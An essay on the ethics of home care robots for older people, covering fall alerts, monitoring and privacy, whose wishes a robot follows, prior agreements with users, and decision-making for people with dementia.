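A robot that keeps watch at night can let carers sleep only if it calls someone when something goes wrong. Louis, the poker player in the focus group stories, has had a weak leg since an accident in his forties, and he falls about once a week. The robot usually helps him up. After one recent fall, though, he lay on the floor for several hours, cold and unable to reach the toilet, and developed a bladder infection that kept him in bed for days. His daughters-in-law took turns to stay with him during the day. They now want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls. Louis doesn't want it to call anyone, because he can usually get himself up and doesn't want them rushing round.

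Jenkins and Draper call this a clear conflict between Louis's interests and those of his carers. How serious the conflict is depends on why nobody came that day, which the story leaves open. If Louis wanted help and couldn't call for it, an alert would have helped both him and his family. If he could have called someone and chose not to, an automatic alert would have overridden his choice, and the main argument for it would be the work that choice created for other people.

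### What an alert does for carers

An automatic alert can save carers work even if it never goes off. If Louis's daughters-in-law know that the robot will call when he is stuck, they don't have to drive over whenever he doesn't answer the phone. A French informal carer told the researchers that an alert would be in the interests of Louis and his family, "who won't have to make unnecessary journeys". Prompt help may also prevent the kind of illness that took up several days of their time.

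An alert for every fall could have the opposite effect. Relatives who came each time would usually find Louis back in his chair. After a few months they might stop hurrying, which would be dangerous on the day he needed them. They would also hear about dozens of falls they now know nothing about, and might worry more. It would help if they could speak to him through the robot before setting out. A voice call would be enough, and would not show him lying on the floor.

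The alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, interviewed 26 people living in Europe, all only children, about caring for parents in other countries, mostly China. One was reassured that both parents wore watches that call for help after a fall. Another imagined receiving an alert and ringing friends near the parents' home, who could get there before the ambulance. But some doubted that access to their parents' health data was worth the loss of privacy when they were too far away to help quickly.

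### A default alert after a delay

The predominant view in all the focus groups was that the robot should summon help after a fall even if its user, Louis, had told it not to. However, participants mostly did not want an alert every time. A Dutch formal carer suggested an alarm if Louis stayed in the same spot for ten minutes. The most common compromise was a default alert after a delay. Louis could choose whom the robot called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited, but he could not switch the alert off completely. Participants did not agree on a maximum delay, and they spoke vaguely of the point at which he would suffer harm without help.

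Draper and Sorell report that some participants pictured the robot as a person standing idly by while Louis lay on the floor. This comparison is a weak reason for an alert, because a robot that doesn't call for help isn't being callous, as a person would be. A British formal carer had a stronger argument, that Louis is not the only person involved. The carer would tell him that an alert was the "bare minimum" his carers needed to go on supporting him at home.

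In 2014, Sorell and Draper started from the opposite presumption, that a robot should not normally report information about its user to outsiders, or let anyone in, without permission. Privacy lets people discover their limits unobserved and plan around them. If a pipe bursts, for example, the robot may turn off the water and ask the householder what to do next. Asking an outsider instead would undermine the householder's autonomy, unless the householder was incapacitated. Sorell and Draper also suggested that competent users might have to decide for themselves what counts as an emergency, as they do with alarms they wear and set off themselves.

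They did allow that a robot should sometimes report a fall against its user's wishes, so the disagreement is about what the robot should do by default. After the focus groups, Draper and Sorell concluded that safety might matter more than they had supposed. They accepted a default alert for falls and suggested that a robot might also alert someone if its user missed enough doses of medicine to be in danger.

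The delay does much to reconcile the two positions. Louis can still fall, get up and tell nobody, which is the kind of privacy Sorell and Draper wanted to protect. If he is unconscious, he cannot give permission, and his silence is no evidence that he is coping.

The robot's choice is harder if Louis is awake, cannot get up and insists that he doesn't want help. An hour on a carpet might not be dangerous enough to justify overruling him for his own good. But days of care followed his last long wait, so his daughters-in-law have a strong claim that somebody should come before it happens again. This claim covers only the falls he can't get up from, and it doesn't require the robot to call his daughters-in-law. If Louis prefers a paid response service, calling it should prevent most of the extra work, though they may still worry.

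Louis's sons are another possibility. Older participants in one British group thought it would be easier for a son to pick him up, and less awkward if he had fallen in the shower.

### A year of Louis's falls

A rough calculation shows how much difference the delay could make. Suppose Louis falls 52 times in a year. The weekly fall comes from the story, but the other numbers are invented. He is up within five minutes after 40 of the falls and in five to ten minutes after another nine. After one fall he gets up by himself in 25 minutes, and after the remaining two he cannot get up at all.

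| Delay before the alert | Calls in a year | Extra time on the floor before each call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | None |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 30 minutes |

Delaying the alert by ten minutes spares the family 49 calls a year but leaves Louis on the floor ten minutes longer the other three times. If the family drove over after every call and each trip took half an hour, their travel would fall from 26 hours a year to an hour and a half. A thirty-minute delay would save only one more call, and Louis would lie there for another twenty minutes both times he couldn't get up.

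The best delay depends on how quickly Louis usually gets up, which the robot could measure without showing the results to his family. But a ten-minute delay that suits most falls could be dangerous if he were bleeding heavily, so the robot could ask Louis whether he is hurt as soon as he falls. If he didn't answer or asked for help, it would call at once. It would wait the full ten minutes only if he said he was all right. This would still avoid most of the needless calls.

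The Apple Watch already works a little like this. According to Apple, if the watch detects a hard fall and the wearer then stays still for about a minute, it sounds an alert and starts a 30-second countdown. Unless the wearer cancels, it then contacts the emergency services and the wearer's emergency contacts. According to an older Apple guide, the watch turns this feature on automatically for people who register their age as 55 or over. It is therefore a default alert with a short delay, but it is much weaker than the focus groups wanted, because Louis could cancel the call and then lie on the floor for hours.

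### Disagreements between parents and children

Louis's family is not unusual in wanting more monitoring than he does. Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed ten mothers and one adult child of each. The mothers lived alone in or near an American city, had several chronic conditions and received meals from the home delivery service Meals on Wheels. The researchers interviewed mother and child separately about three kinds of monitoring, and counted how many would consider using each, now or in the future:

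| Technology | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web cameras running 24 hours a day | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed about a device, the child liked it and the mother did not. Three of the children were already thinking about installing a camera and said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all. Their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy.

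None of the children expected their mother to understand what the devices did, yet every mother could explain them in her own words. Seven of the children thought it unimportant that their mother fully understand, and nine were confident that they could persuade her to accept monitoring. The study was small and the participants had not used the devices, so it cannot show how common such disagreements are. But it does give reason to be careful when a family says that "Mum is fine with it", because she may have agreed to something that nobody properly explained, or given in to pressure from her child.

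A few of the children whom Tian and colleagues interviewed would secretly install monitoring if a parent were seriously ill or losing the ability to judge. Many others thought that a parent's refusal should stand. One imagined a parent objecting to a child who wanted to see heart rate data: "You are my child, not my doctor."

People may also change their minds as their health changes. In Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues (2025), *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, 112 adults aged 50 and over in the New York region answered questions about home sensors. The odds that they would accept several bathroom sensors were more than three times as high when they imagined being ill as when they were healthy. Another interview study, *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, found that older people considered video surveillance acceptable only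 for those with advanced cognitive decline, and never imagined being in that position themselves. So a woman who accepts bathroom sensors after an operation has not agreed to keep them for good, and someone should ask her again once she has recovered.

### Health records

Louis uses his robot to send blood pressure readings to his doctor, who sometimes changes his medication as a result. Focus group participants were largely happy for health professionals to get such information directly from a robot. Jenkins and Draper were surprised that the older people were the most willing, since it was their privacy at stake. Participants were more concerned about relatives seeing it. One older British participant thought Louis's daughters-in-law should know about falls he couldn't get up from, but not "anything that's too personal".

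The people in Schoenfeld and colleagues' survey were more open with their families. About 80% would regularly share sensor data with health care providers and 71% with family, but fewer than 60% would share it with paid carers, friends, neighbours or a monitoring company. But in the discussion sessions, participants feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving their homes. The survey question covered sensor data in general, and a mother might be glad for her son to see that she is up and about but not want him to count her stumbles.

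Access by professionals can also cause problems. For example, the robot's records could show Marie's nurse that she has been walking less than she claims. A Dutch formal carer liked the idea that patients "cannot cheat" when a robot takes the measurements. Draper and Sorell, however, think that someone who needs a robot should be as free as other patients to mislead a doctor about how much they drink or whether they take their tablets.

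They consider the objection that this makes the robot an accomplice in Marie's dishonesty. It may also harm her, because a nurse who believes she is walking might change a treatment that was working. But the nurse can ask to see the record, and Marie can refuse. A British formal carer suggested that Marie and the nurse look at a printout together, which would give Marie a chance to explain that walking hurts.

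A robot may need to collect information that it never shares. Suppose it reminds a woman to take a tablet only when she has forgotten. To do this, it must track whether she has taken it, whereas a simple alarm would go off regardless. Tracking lets her rely on her own memory first and makes her less likely to take the tablet twice, and the robot can provide both benefits without showing her daughter the record.

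### Drinks and visitors

A robot that pours a man's whisky could also count the glasses. If it sent the count to his daughter every evening, he might drink less just to avoid an argument, so reporting can restrict him almost as much as refusing to pour. One of the mothers in Berridge and Wetle's study expected a camera to restrict her eating in this way, because she would be afraid to "cheat" by taking something from the fridge that she wasn't supposed to have.

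The daughter has a better claim to information about what the drinking does to her. But if she gets up at night to help him, she already knows that without a list of his drinks. A doctor about to prescribe sleeping tablets has a better reason to want to know how much he drinks, and can ask him.

Visitors raise a similar problem. Most of the mothers worried that monitoring could intrude on romantic relationships. One who opposed sensors said she was in love and felt 35 again. Schoenfeld and colleagues' participants did not want their families to know "when they are entertaining". They also worried about the privacy of their guests, including grandchildren, who have not agreed to monitoring even if the householder has.

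Draper and Sorell argue that a robot might intrude less than a human carer. A carer who finds an unexpected person in the householder's bed, or overhears a call to a betting office, forms an opinion about it and has to decide what to say if a relative asks. A robot isn't curious and doesn't judge, but it could produce a complete list of overnight guests, whereas a home help will forget most of what she sees. The robot is therefore less intrusive only if other people can't get at its records.

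Draper and Sorell want the older person to control access to the robot's data. They would normally let the user veto sharing it with the authority that supplied the robot, formal carers, family, or particular people in any of these groups. Jenkins and Draper suggest that a user might also let carers look at the data only when the user is present, and that everyone should revisit these choices from time to time.

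An older person's veto over what the robot shares can hurt a carer who used to know more. A daughter who has always noted how often her mother gets out of her chair may find that the robot now records this and that she can't see the results. This is one way a robot could cause the resentment that Jenkins and Draper fear among relatives. Her mother therefore has a good reason to share that record, but she can still keep others private, such as who came to supper.

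### Turning the monitoring off

Schoenfeld and colleagues' participants were adamant that they should be able to turn monitoring on and off. Draper and Sorell suggest a compromise in which users can interrupt it for short, or at least clearly defined, periods, for instance to have a private conversation. They also warn that a carer who mistreats an older person could force them to turn the monitoring off. They cite a British survey in which 2.6% of people aged 66 and over in private households reported mistreatment by a relative, close friend or care worker in the past year.

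Draper and Sorell reply that a victim in this position might be no worse off than without a robot. That may be too optimistic, because other people may have come to rely on the robot. If a sister has stopped visiting because she thinks the robot is monitoring the situation, the victim has lost a human witness, and the abuser can still have the robot switched off.

A pause that ended automatically after an hour would limit the danger, and a simple fall sensor could keep working during it. The robot could also record when each pause began and ended. If a nurse noticed that the monitoring always stopped when a nephew visited, she could ask about it in private. But the same record could reveal a love affair. Showing it to a professional outside the family would be safer than showing it to relatives, and even then the older person should know that it exists.

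### Monitoring the carers

Some formal carers realised that a robot could watch them as well. One in the Netherlands disliked the thought of a device that could "turn against me". Draper and Sorell do not think that using a robot to check on care violates formal carers' privacy, since good care already involves keeping records that others can audit. They are more concerned about the older person's privacy, because a recording might show that person naked or capture a private conversation. Recording would almost certainly need the older person's consent, except where there were suspicions of both poor care and intimidation.

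In *Cameras on beds*, Berridge, Halpern and Levy raise the same problem about cameras in American nursing homes. Families may want a camera because they fear abuse, but it also threatens the resident's privacy and dignity. Jenkins and Draper add that an older person who knows the robot is checking on a carer may lose trust in that carer.

Monitoring can also make a formal carer's job harder. Draper and Sorell expect hostility to the robot if it adds to the time pressure on carers, unless employers also use the information to improve working conditions. For example, a record showing that visits regularly overrun could help carers argue for longer ones.

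Carers who live with the older person can lose more privacy to monitoring than a visiting nurse, because they are at home too. *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a study of relatives looking after people with mild cognitive impairment, quotes a relative whose father had a camera to stop him getting lost. The camera also recorded the rest of the family in the living room. A son who had put a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable when it showed her changing her clothes. The older person's consent is therefore not enough in a shared home, and a carer may have good reasons to want less monitoring.

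### What a companion robot reports to the family

According to its maker's website, the tabletop companion robot ElliQ already tells the user's primary contact about changes such as pain or feeling unwell, but only with the user's explicit consent. It is not an emergency device. According to ElliQ's information for families, the primary contact can use every feature of an app for carers, while other relatives can be invited to communicate with the user.

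The trade publication The Robot Report describes the app as letting carers track health and activity and set care goals, which the robot then promotes at home. A later article there relays the company's claim that ElliQ can detect subtle shifts in sleep, mood and daily activity and alert relatives and clinicians. The robot can also score how well someone manages everyday tasks by using ordinary conversation, for instance about a trip to the market. Care providers and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, can receive these scores.

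Berlinger et al. (2026) note in *Building a companion* that ElliQ cannot access or manage financial data, even if someone asks it to, so a family could not use it to look through a gambler's bank account. According to ElliQ's *Privacy Policy*, a ring of light shows when the microphone is on. A visitor may not know what the light means, even if the user does.

Asking for explicit consent fits Sorell and Draper's presumption against reporting without permission. But a woman who agreed to health updates when the robot arrived may not realise, months later, that her chat about the market is also a test of how well she is coping. Jenkins and Draper point out that a companion may do less good if its user doesn't trust it to keep things private. They would still put safety ahead of companionship. But most of what ElliQ can report is much less urgent than a fall, so the robot has time to ask, "Shall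 I tell your daughter that your hip hurts?"

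## Who the robot answers to: roles, ownership and prior agreements

A robot that asks its user before telling her daughter anything treats the user as the person in charge. But the daughter may have bought the robot, or a council may have lent it, and either might expect a say in what it does. One way to decide who the robot answers to is to ask which human job it is doing.

### Four roles and a glass of whisky

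Suppose an 80-year-old widow has mental capacity, lives alone and takes tablets for high blood pressure. One evening she asks her robot for a second whisky.

A robot acting as a servant would bring the older woman the whisky and not tell her daughter. Sorell and Draper describe servants as people paid to do their employer's bidding, usually without question, and they expect a robot in this role to keep household matters private.

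A nurse has her own ideas about what helps a patient. She would probably not pour the whisky, and she might note how much the widow drinks, but she could not lock the bottle away from a patient with capacity. Louis plays online poker through his robot, and one older British participant in the ACCOMPANY focus groups said that a robot that let him do this would be like a nurse arriving and saying, "Shall we have a game of poker?" The comparison is unfair to Louis because he starts the game himself. The robot is more like a nurse whom he asks to pass him his tablet computer, and few people would expect her to refuse.

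For the companion role, Sorell and Draper look to the paid companions of late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century England, who lived with their employers and were something between a friend and a servant. They might hear secrets and help with light duties such as sewing, but they had very little say. A paid companion would pour the widow's whisky, while a real friend might refuse and tell her that she had had enough, so what a companion robot should do depends on how much friendship one reads into the role.

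A robot acting as a family representative does what the relatives would do if they were there. The ACCOMPANY designers rejected this role for their robot, and it is less useful to a worried family than it sounds. If the widow's daughter would refuse to pour a second glass but her brother would pour it, somebody has to decide which of them the robot represents. The daughter could decline to pour, but she would have no right to stop her mother from pouring it herself, and a robot acting for the daughter has no more authority than she does.

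The same robot may do several of these jobs in a day. It might take the widow's blood pressure in the morning, keep her company at lunch, put through a call from her daughter and fetch things in the evening. Giving each task its own role doesn't help, because the whisky involves two roles. The robot would bring it as a servant, but drinking it may affect the blood pressure that the robot measures as a nurse.

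Jenkins and Draper noticed that focus group participants switched between views of the robot's role, using whichever best supported their intuition about a story. If people pick the role after deciding what the robot should do, the role cannot be their reason for the decision. Draper and Sorell expect something similar in real homes. The widow can call the robot her servant when she wants a drink, and her daughter can call it a nurse.

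Several simple devices might avoid the confusion, because people don't expect a device like a blood pressure monitor to decide whether its user may drink whisky. Draper and Sorell point out that this would sacrifice "presence", by which they mean company that stops a person feeling alone. Not everyone puts company first. *Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot* reports a survey of 475 students, who agreed most strongly that a robot should be a useful device, there when needed and with no other interaction. That statement scored 3.9 on average, compared with 3.5 for an assistant and 3.3 for a companion. However, the students were not rating robots for their own use, and they doubted that older people were prepared to interact with a robot at all.

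### Whether a coach may disobey

An older person's requests can defeat the purpose of a robot meant to keep her active. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, examine what the ACCOMPANY focus groups said about Marie, who has leg ulcers and sends her robot to the kitchen for water instead of walking there with it. The researchers call her robot a "re-enablement coach" and ask whether such a coach may refuse an order so that its user keeps an ability she might otherwise lose.

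Most of the older participants thought the user should stay in control, even if other people disapprove of her decisions. One in Birmingham disliked the idea of "being nagged at" and said she had the same right as any adult not to do as she was told. Informal carers largely agreed, except where the older person was cognitively impaired. Some professionals wanted further exceptions, usually for safety.

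Participants also had practical doubts about a disobedient robot, because it would not know whether Marie was having a bad day, was in more pain than usual or had a hangover. A Dutch informal carer expected their own father to respond with "switch that device off". But an older British participant who had spent four months in a chair wanted the robot to be more forthright, because it takes a lot of persuasion to get up when you know it will hurt.

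Bedaf and colleagues conclude that potential users may find it unacceptable to program a robot to resist commands. This worries them because a robot that does everything can become a "wedge", widening the gap between what its user can do and what living at home requires. The user's family may have to fill that gap. French care workers had already met clients who felt they were paying to have things done for them and disliked being told they were paying for help doing things themselves. The study did not measure whether a robot has this effect, and the researchers report that dominant speakers drowned out others in some of the discussion groups.

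The robot also has to stop refusing to bring water at some point, because Marie might become dehydrated. If she knows that it will give in, she can just wait. A robot coach like this can only delay her drink, so disobedience is a weak tool even for people who approve of it.

The older participants wanted the user to be in control, but they also thought that someone who had accepted a robot on agreed terms should honour those terms, even when the robot seemed to nag. These views are compatible if control includes the ability to make commitments in advance. If Marie has asked the robot not to bring her water on weekday mornings, it is following her instructions when it refuses to do so on Tuesday, provided that she can still cancel the arrangement.

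### Emma, Jack and the robot's owner

Whom the robot answers to could also depend on who owns it. In February 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot design and policy, ran a poll about two imaginary patients. Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too frail to fetch things or cook. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her robot to bring her alcohol. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. He asks his robot for junk food, although his doctor has told him to eat healthily.

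Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. The numbers choosing "sometimes" and "often" hardly changed, while those choosing "always" and "never" changed a lot. Almost half of the people who answered "always" when the patient owned the robot switched to "never" when someone else owned it.

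Respondents split evenly when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it. This does not necessarily contradict their answers about Emma and Jack, since the half who thought ownership mattered could account for the whole change.

In the comments, some people reasoned that patients may do what they like with their own property, and others that a robot should do whatever is best for the patient. A third group wanted a compromise. One suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, and another that patient and doctor go through the programming together.

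The poll is weak evidence of what the public thinks, and weaker still of what older people think. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) was open to any reader, so the respondents were visitors to a robotics website who chose to answer. They considered both kinds of ownership, and the contrast may have encouraged them to give a different answer for each. "Someone else" could also mean a daughter, a hospital or an insurance company, which would have different claims over Emma's robot. Emma was described as an alcoholic, which will have affected the answers, so the figures can't be applied to someone who has one whisky a night.

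### What buying a robot entitles a relative to

Relatives may well pay for the robot. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) surveyed 67 exhibition visitors, aged 28 on average, who had tried four robot pets. Of these, 39 said they would buy one for an older relative. Among the 21 who would not, some thought the pets too expensive, and one wrote, "They can decide themselves." The survey shows that people are willing to buy robots for their relatives, but it doesn't show that they want to control what the robots do, because these pets cannot serve or withhold things such as whisky.

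A son who pays for his mother's robot has some claim to a say in what it does. He may not want his money to help supply her with whisky, just as he might decline to buy her a bottle. If buyers had no say, some would not buy a robot, and older people with little money would have to manage without one.

If a son gives his mother a robot, it belongs to her, and he has no more right to control how she uses it than to choose whom she calls on a telephone he gave her. If he only lends her the robot, he may ask for it back, but that does not entitle him to decide how she spends her evenings while she has it. She could also find it hard to resist a threat to take the robot away once it has replaced her home help.

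If the robot's owner had the final say, an older person's freedom would depend on whether she could afford to buy the robot herself. Suppose two widows have the same health and habits, but one bought her own robot and the other's son bought hers. Only the first could be sure of getting her evening whisky. The second is less independent because she relies on her son for the robot, but she is just as autonomous, so her choice about the whisky should count equally.

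Older people seem to care about this kind of control. The nursing home residents whom Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed would not have owned their robot, but they wanted a say in which services they used, such as whether it should only remind them about therapy or also walk there with them. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older participants gave higher ratings than caregivers did to having control over a robot and being able to switch it off. Yang and colleagues also cite research that links a greater sense of control to better physical health and well-being in older adults. If the link is causal, a son who takes over his mother's robot to protect her health may do her some harm.

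The buyer's claim is strongest before the purchase. The son can tell his mother that he will pay only for a robot that doesn't handle alcohol, and she can accept it, refuse it or look for another. His case is much weaker if he finds out about the whisky and wants to change the settings six months later.

### Three ways to settle a dispute

Participants in the ACCOMPANY focus groups resolved the disputes in the stories through negotiation, the norms of a role, or a prior agreement, meaning terms settled with the older person before the robot arrives.

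Draper and Sorell report that older participants looked for compromises in which everyone conceded something. For example, Frank could have "a taste" of the online fishing forum before rejecting it. Informal carers relied more on persuasion. Formal carers talked about negotiating, and one wanted flexible times for Marie's walks so that they wouldn't clash with a favourite television programme. A French participant suggested that Frank's daughter could pretend to press the wrong button, so that he would see the forum as if by chance. This would trick Frank rather than persuade him, and he might trust both his daughter and the robot less if he found out.

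When no compromise was possible, the older participants tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail. Informal carers accepted that they might have to give in, while formal carers were less willing to make concessions.

Many participants doubted that a robot could negotiate and assumed that a person would have to do it. Draper and Sorell explain part of the difficulty by arguing that good persuasion addresses someone's reasons for refusing. Offering to walk beside a woman and lend an arm helps if she is afraid of tripping in the park, but offering to get wet with her doesn't help if she simply dislikes walking in the rain. They suspect that a robot's "let's do it together" might always be patronising, because the robot cannot appreciate what the walk is for. A robot can also keep asking indefinitely, so it may wear its user down until she complies, which is coercion.

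Paid carers already mediate between older people and their families, according to *We Are the Dirty Hands (2026)*, a study of professional caregivers' ideas for a home care system that uses ambient intelligence (sensors and software in the background). One caregiver said that clients will sometimes "listen to the caregiver better than the family members".

As the widow's whisky showed, each side can appeal to the norms of whichever role suits it. A prior agreement seems firmer. "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," said an older Dutch participant, who concluded that Marie had to accept what the robot did. But the stories do not mention any agreement, and an assumed agreement, unlike a real one, can have whatever terms support the outcome a participant prefers.

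### Draper and Sorell's proposed agreement

Draper and Sorell propose that the older person should make an actual agreement with the body that provides the robot, such as a council or health authority. It would state what that body hopes to achieve, and they assume that this includes helping the person to live autonomously and independently. Ideally, someone would meet each potential user face to face. The process would include:

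1. **Information.** The older person learns what the robot can do.
2. **Consultation.** She discusses which of its functions might be useful to her.
3. **A right to refuse.** She learns how she can refuse or stop cooperating with the robot, even over functions she finds useful.
4. **A trial.** She lives with the robot for a while, possibly before the options to refuse take effect. She might also try living without it again, to see what losing it would be like.
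5. **Control over data.** She can normally veto sharing with particular groups or people.
6. **A review.** If she repeatedly fails to keep to the agreement, this eventually leads to an interview about removing the robot, at which she can see and discuss the evidence.

The review does not have to end in removal. She might decide to cooperate more, reconsider whether living alone still suits her, or show that the agreement was faulty.

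Emma's agreement might require the robot to bring her alcohol up to a daily limit she has settled with her doctor, and to report the amount to the doctor but not to her family. Anyone unsure whether the robot should bring another glass could then check the agreement instead of arguing about whether the robot is a nurse or a servant.

Such terms are useful only if the robot has settings to match. According to *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, older adults were fairly comfortable sharing many types of data with the person who mainly supported them, but only if they had basic controls that these products do not offer as standard. Jenkins and Draper point out that a robot that is easy to adapt suits more people but is also easier for a domineering relative to take over. One solution would be to let relatives propose changes that take effect only when the user confirms them. Changes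 to medical settings might also need a clinician's approval. Participants largely thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should have consulted medical staff before they took away his walking sticks.

### Consent when the alternative is a care home

Two British participants had different agreements in mind. One, in a group of older people, assumed that Marie had freely chosen the robot without being threatened with a care home. The other, an informal carer, wanted users to sign a statement accepting the robot "instead of going into a care home", because it was there for health and safety as well as convenience.

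Consent can be valid even when the alternative is bad. Someone who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die has still agreed to it. It matters more whether the alternative is real and whether somebody is using it to obtain other concessions. If a council cannot keep Louis safe at home without a fall alert, it should tell him so and let him decide. It should not add a ban on poker, because poker is not the reason he might need a care home. It should also not limit his drinking unless that was making him fall.

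A family may also force a social robot on a person who has capacity, which Leineweber and colleagues list as a hazard. They also note that whoever explains the robot gains power, since that person can choose what to leave out. *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly* goes further, arguing that informed consent "appears illusory" because of the complicated information, the risk of coercion by relatives who want relief from caring, and doubts about older people's cognitive ability. This is too pessimistic about people with capacity, who consent to complicated surgery every day, but it is a good reason to have someone independent explain the robot while the family is out of the room.

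A trial should also make consent better informed, because most people will learn more from a few weeks with a robot than from a leaflet. But a trial without the option to refuse seems a mistake, and someone who hates the robot by the third day ought to be able to send it back.

Marie has the right to ignore each prompt to walk to the window, but she may lose the robot if she ignores enough of them. Many participants thought it reasonable for the authority that paid for the robot to give it to somebody else. An older French participant compared such a user to a patient who sees a doctor and then doesn't take the medicine. But doctors do not usually stop treating such patients. Sorell and Draper had themselves noted that taking away a robot with many functions removes the useful ones too. Marie would lose the antibiotic reminders she is grateful for. It would be fairer to switch off the prompts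 she ignores, unless robots are scarce and somebody else needs hers more.

### A place for carers in the negotiation

Draper and Sorell say that informal carers' interests should play some part in the negotiations unless the robot can do everything the carers do. But in the process they describe, informal carers appear only as people who might receive data. A daughter who gets up at night when her father has been drinking should have a larger part than that.

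If she takes part, she can say what she is willing to do, such as coming four evenings a week but not staying overnight. Her father would then know, before he settles the terms, that a third whisky may leave him waiting for a paid carer. She could also make promises, such as not asking for the record of his drinks.

The daughter should not have a veto over the terms. She already has a good deal of influence because she can refuse to do more work, and a veto would extend that influence to parts of her father's life that place no burden on her.

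### Changing one's mind

Suppose Emma sets her daily limit on Monday and asks for more on Friday. If the robot brings more at once, the limit achieves nothing. If it always refuses, she can't reverse her decision, although other adults can abandon a resolution whenever they like.

A delay would be a reasonable compromise. Emma could lower the limit immediately, but an increase would take effect only the next day. British gambling sites similarly make customers wait at least 24 hours before an increase in their deposit limit applies. The delay gives a craving time to pass and still leaves the decision to Emma. If she asks for the higher limit again on Saturday morning, when she is sober, she has probably changed her mind, and the robot should no longer hold her to the old terms. Her doctor may want to talk to her about it, and her daughter may want to reconsider what help she can offer.

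People also change their minds because their lives change. A woman who agreed to daily walking prompts may develop arthritis, or her daughter may move away. Under Draper and Sorell's proposal, a review begins when the user fails to cooperate, so she might have to break the agreement to get it changed. It would be better to let her ask for a review at any time, and to hold one every few months regardless. But these safeguards work only if she can understand the terms and object to them, which dementia may eventually prevent.

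## When the older person has dementia

A retired postman of 83 has moderate Alzheimer's disease and lives with his wife. At four in the morning he asks the robot for his coat and shoes because he thinks he is late for his round. If he had capacity, he would decide whether to go out, and his wife could only decline to go with him. But he gets lost in his own street, so she has to get up and follow him. She would normally speak for him, but she has her own interest in this decision, because she could sleep if the robot left the coat on its hook.

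### Capacity that comes and goes

The postman may be able to choose his breakfast at eight o'clock but unable to decide about a walk at four. Most of his requests don't require an assessment of his capacity. If he asks for his glasses, the robot should bring them regardless, since nobody has a reason to refuse.

Decisions that can wait should be made at a time of day when the person with dementia is thinking clearly. If a man is usually clearest in the late morning, his wife could ask him then whether he would like the robot to tell him the time when he gets up at night. His answer is a better guide to the robot's settings than anything he says when he is more confused.

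In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that the right to autonomy depends on a general capacity to run one's life by a coherent set of values, not on the ability to handle a particular decision. This capacity extends over time, so nobody can have it "periodically", and someone whose wishes in one lucid spell contradict those in the next doesn't have it at all. Dworkin would therefore not accept that a man with dementia who is lucid every morning regains his autonomy each time.

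English law assesses mental capacity separately for each decision, which seems safer for someone living with a robot than a single general assessment. A man with serious dementia may still understand what a third biscuit will do to his blood sugar, but a general finding that he lacked capacity would let his family overrule him about the biscuit and everything else.

### When the carer speaks for the person

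If someone cannot make a decision, a relative often makes it for them. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, interviewed 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. All three groups accepted that the family or the healthcare team could decide about monitoring devices for a person with dementia, after explaining the devices' purpose to that person. The US President's Council on Bioethics was sceptical of living wills and favoured trusting loved ones who "rightly bear the burden of providing care and making decisions".

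The postman's wife knows him better than any official could, but she also gains if the robot keeps him indoors. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest. A strict reading could disqualify almost every relative who helps, and leave the decision to someone who barely knows him.

It would be better for the carer to keep her own needs separate from what she says the person with dementia wants. She can say that she can't go on getting up at four, and other people can then weigh her claim or find someone to cover the nights. If she says instead that he wouldn't want to go out, they may mistake her tiredness for his wish. One check is to ask whether she would still want the restriction if somebody else did the night shift. If she wouldn't, the restriction is for her sake rather than his.

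### Three standards for deciding

Suppose the wife and a nurse sit down to settle what the robot should do about the coat.

They could use substituted judgement, which means trying to work out what the postman would have wanted in these circumstances if he still had capacity. He loved early walks, but he was also a considerate husband who would never have got his wife out of bed for one. Under this standard, her sleep counts because it mattered to him. However, she is the main witness to what he was like, and she may remember him as more considerate than he was.

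Or they could ask what is best for him now. Courts have usually taken this best interests standard to mean general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, though it can also take account of what a particular person values. The Mental Capacity Act uses a best interests standard and requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes and to consult carers where practicable. A walk might do the postman good, or he might slip on the ice. His wife's health matters under this standard because he depends on her and may have to move into a care home if she collapses.

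Dworkin asks, but does not answer, whether it is against a man's own interests to let him become a serious burden to others, even if he now wants the care that would make him one. It might be, if people lead better lives when they are not such a burden. This conclusion would be very convenient for families, because almost anything that relieved the man's wife would then count as a benefit to him.

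In the orthodox legal view described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision-makers should follow an advance directive (instructions the person left while competent) if there is one. If there isn't, they should use substituted judgement, and rely on best interests only when they know too little about the person's earlier values.

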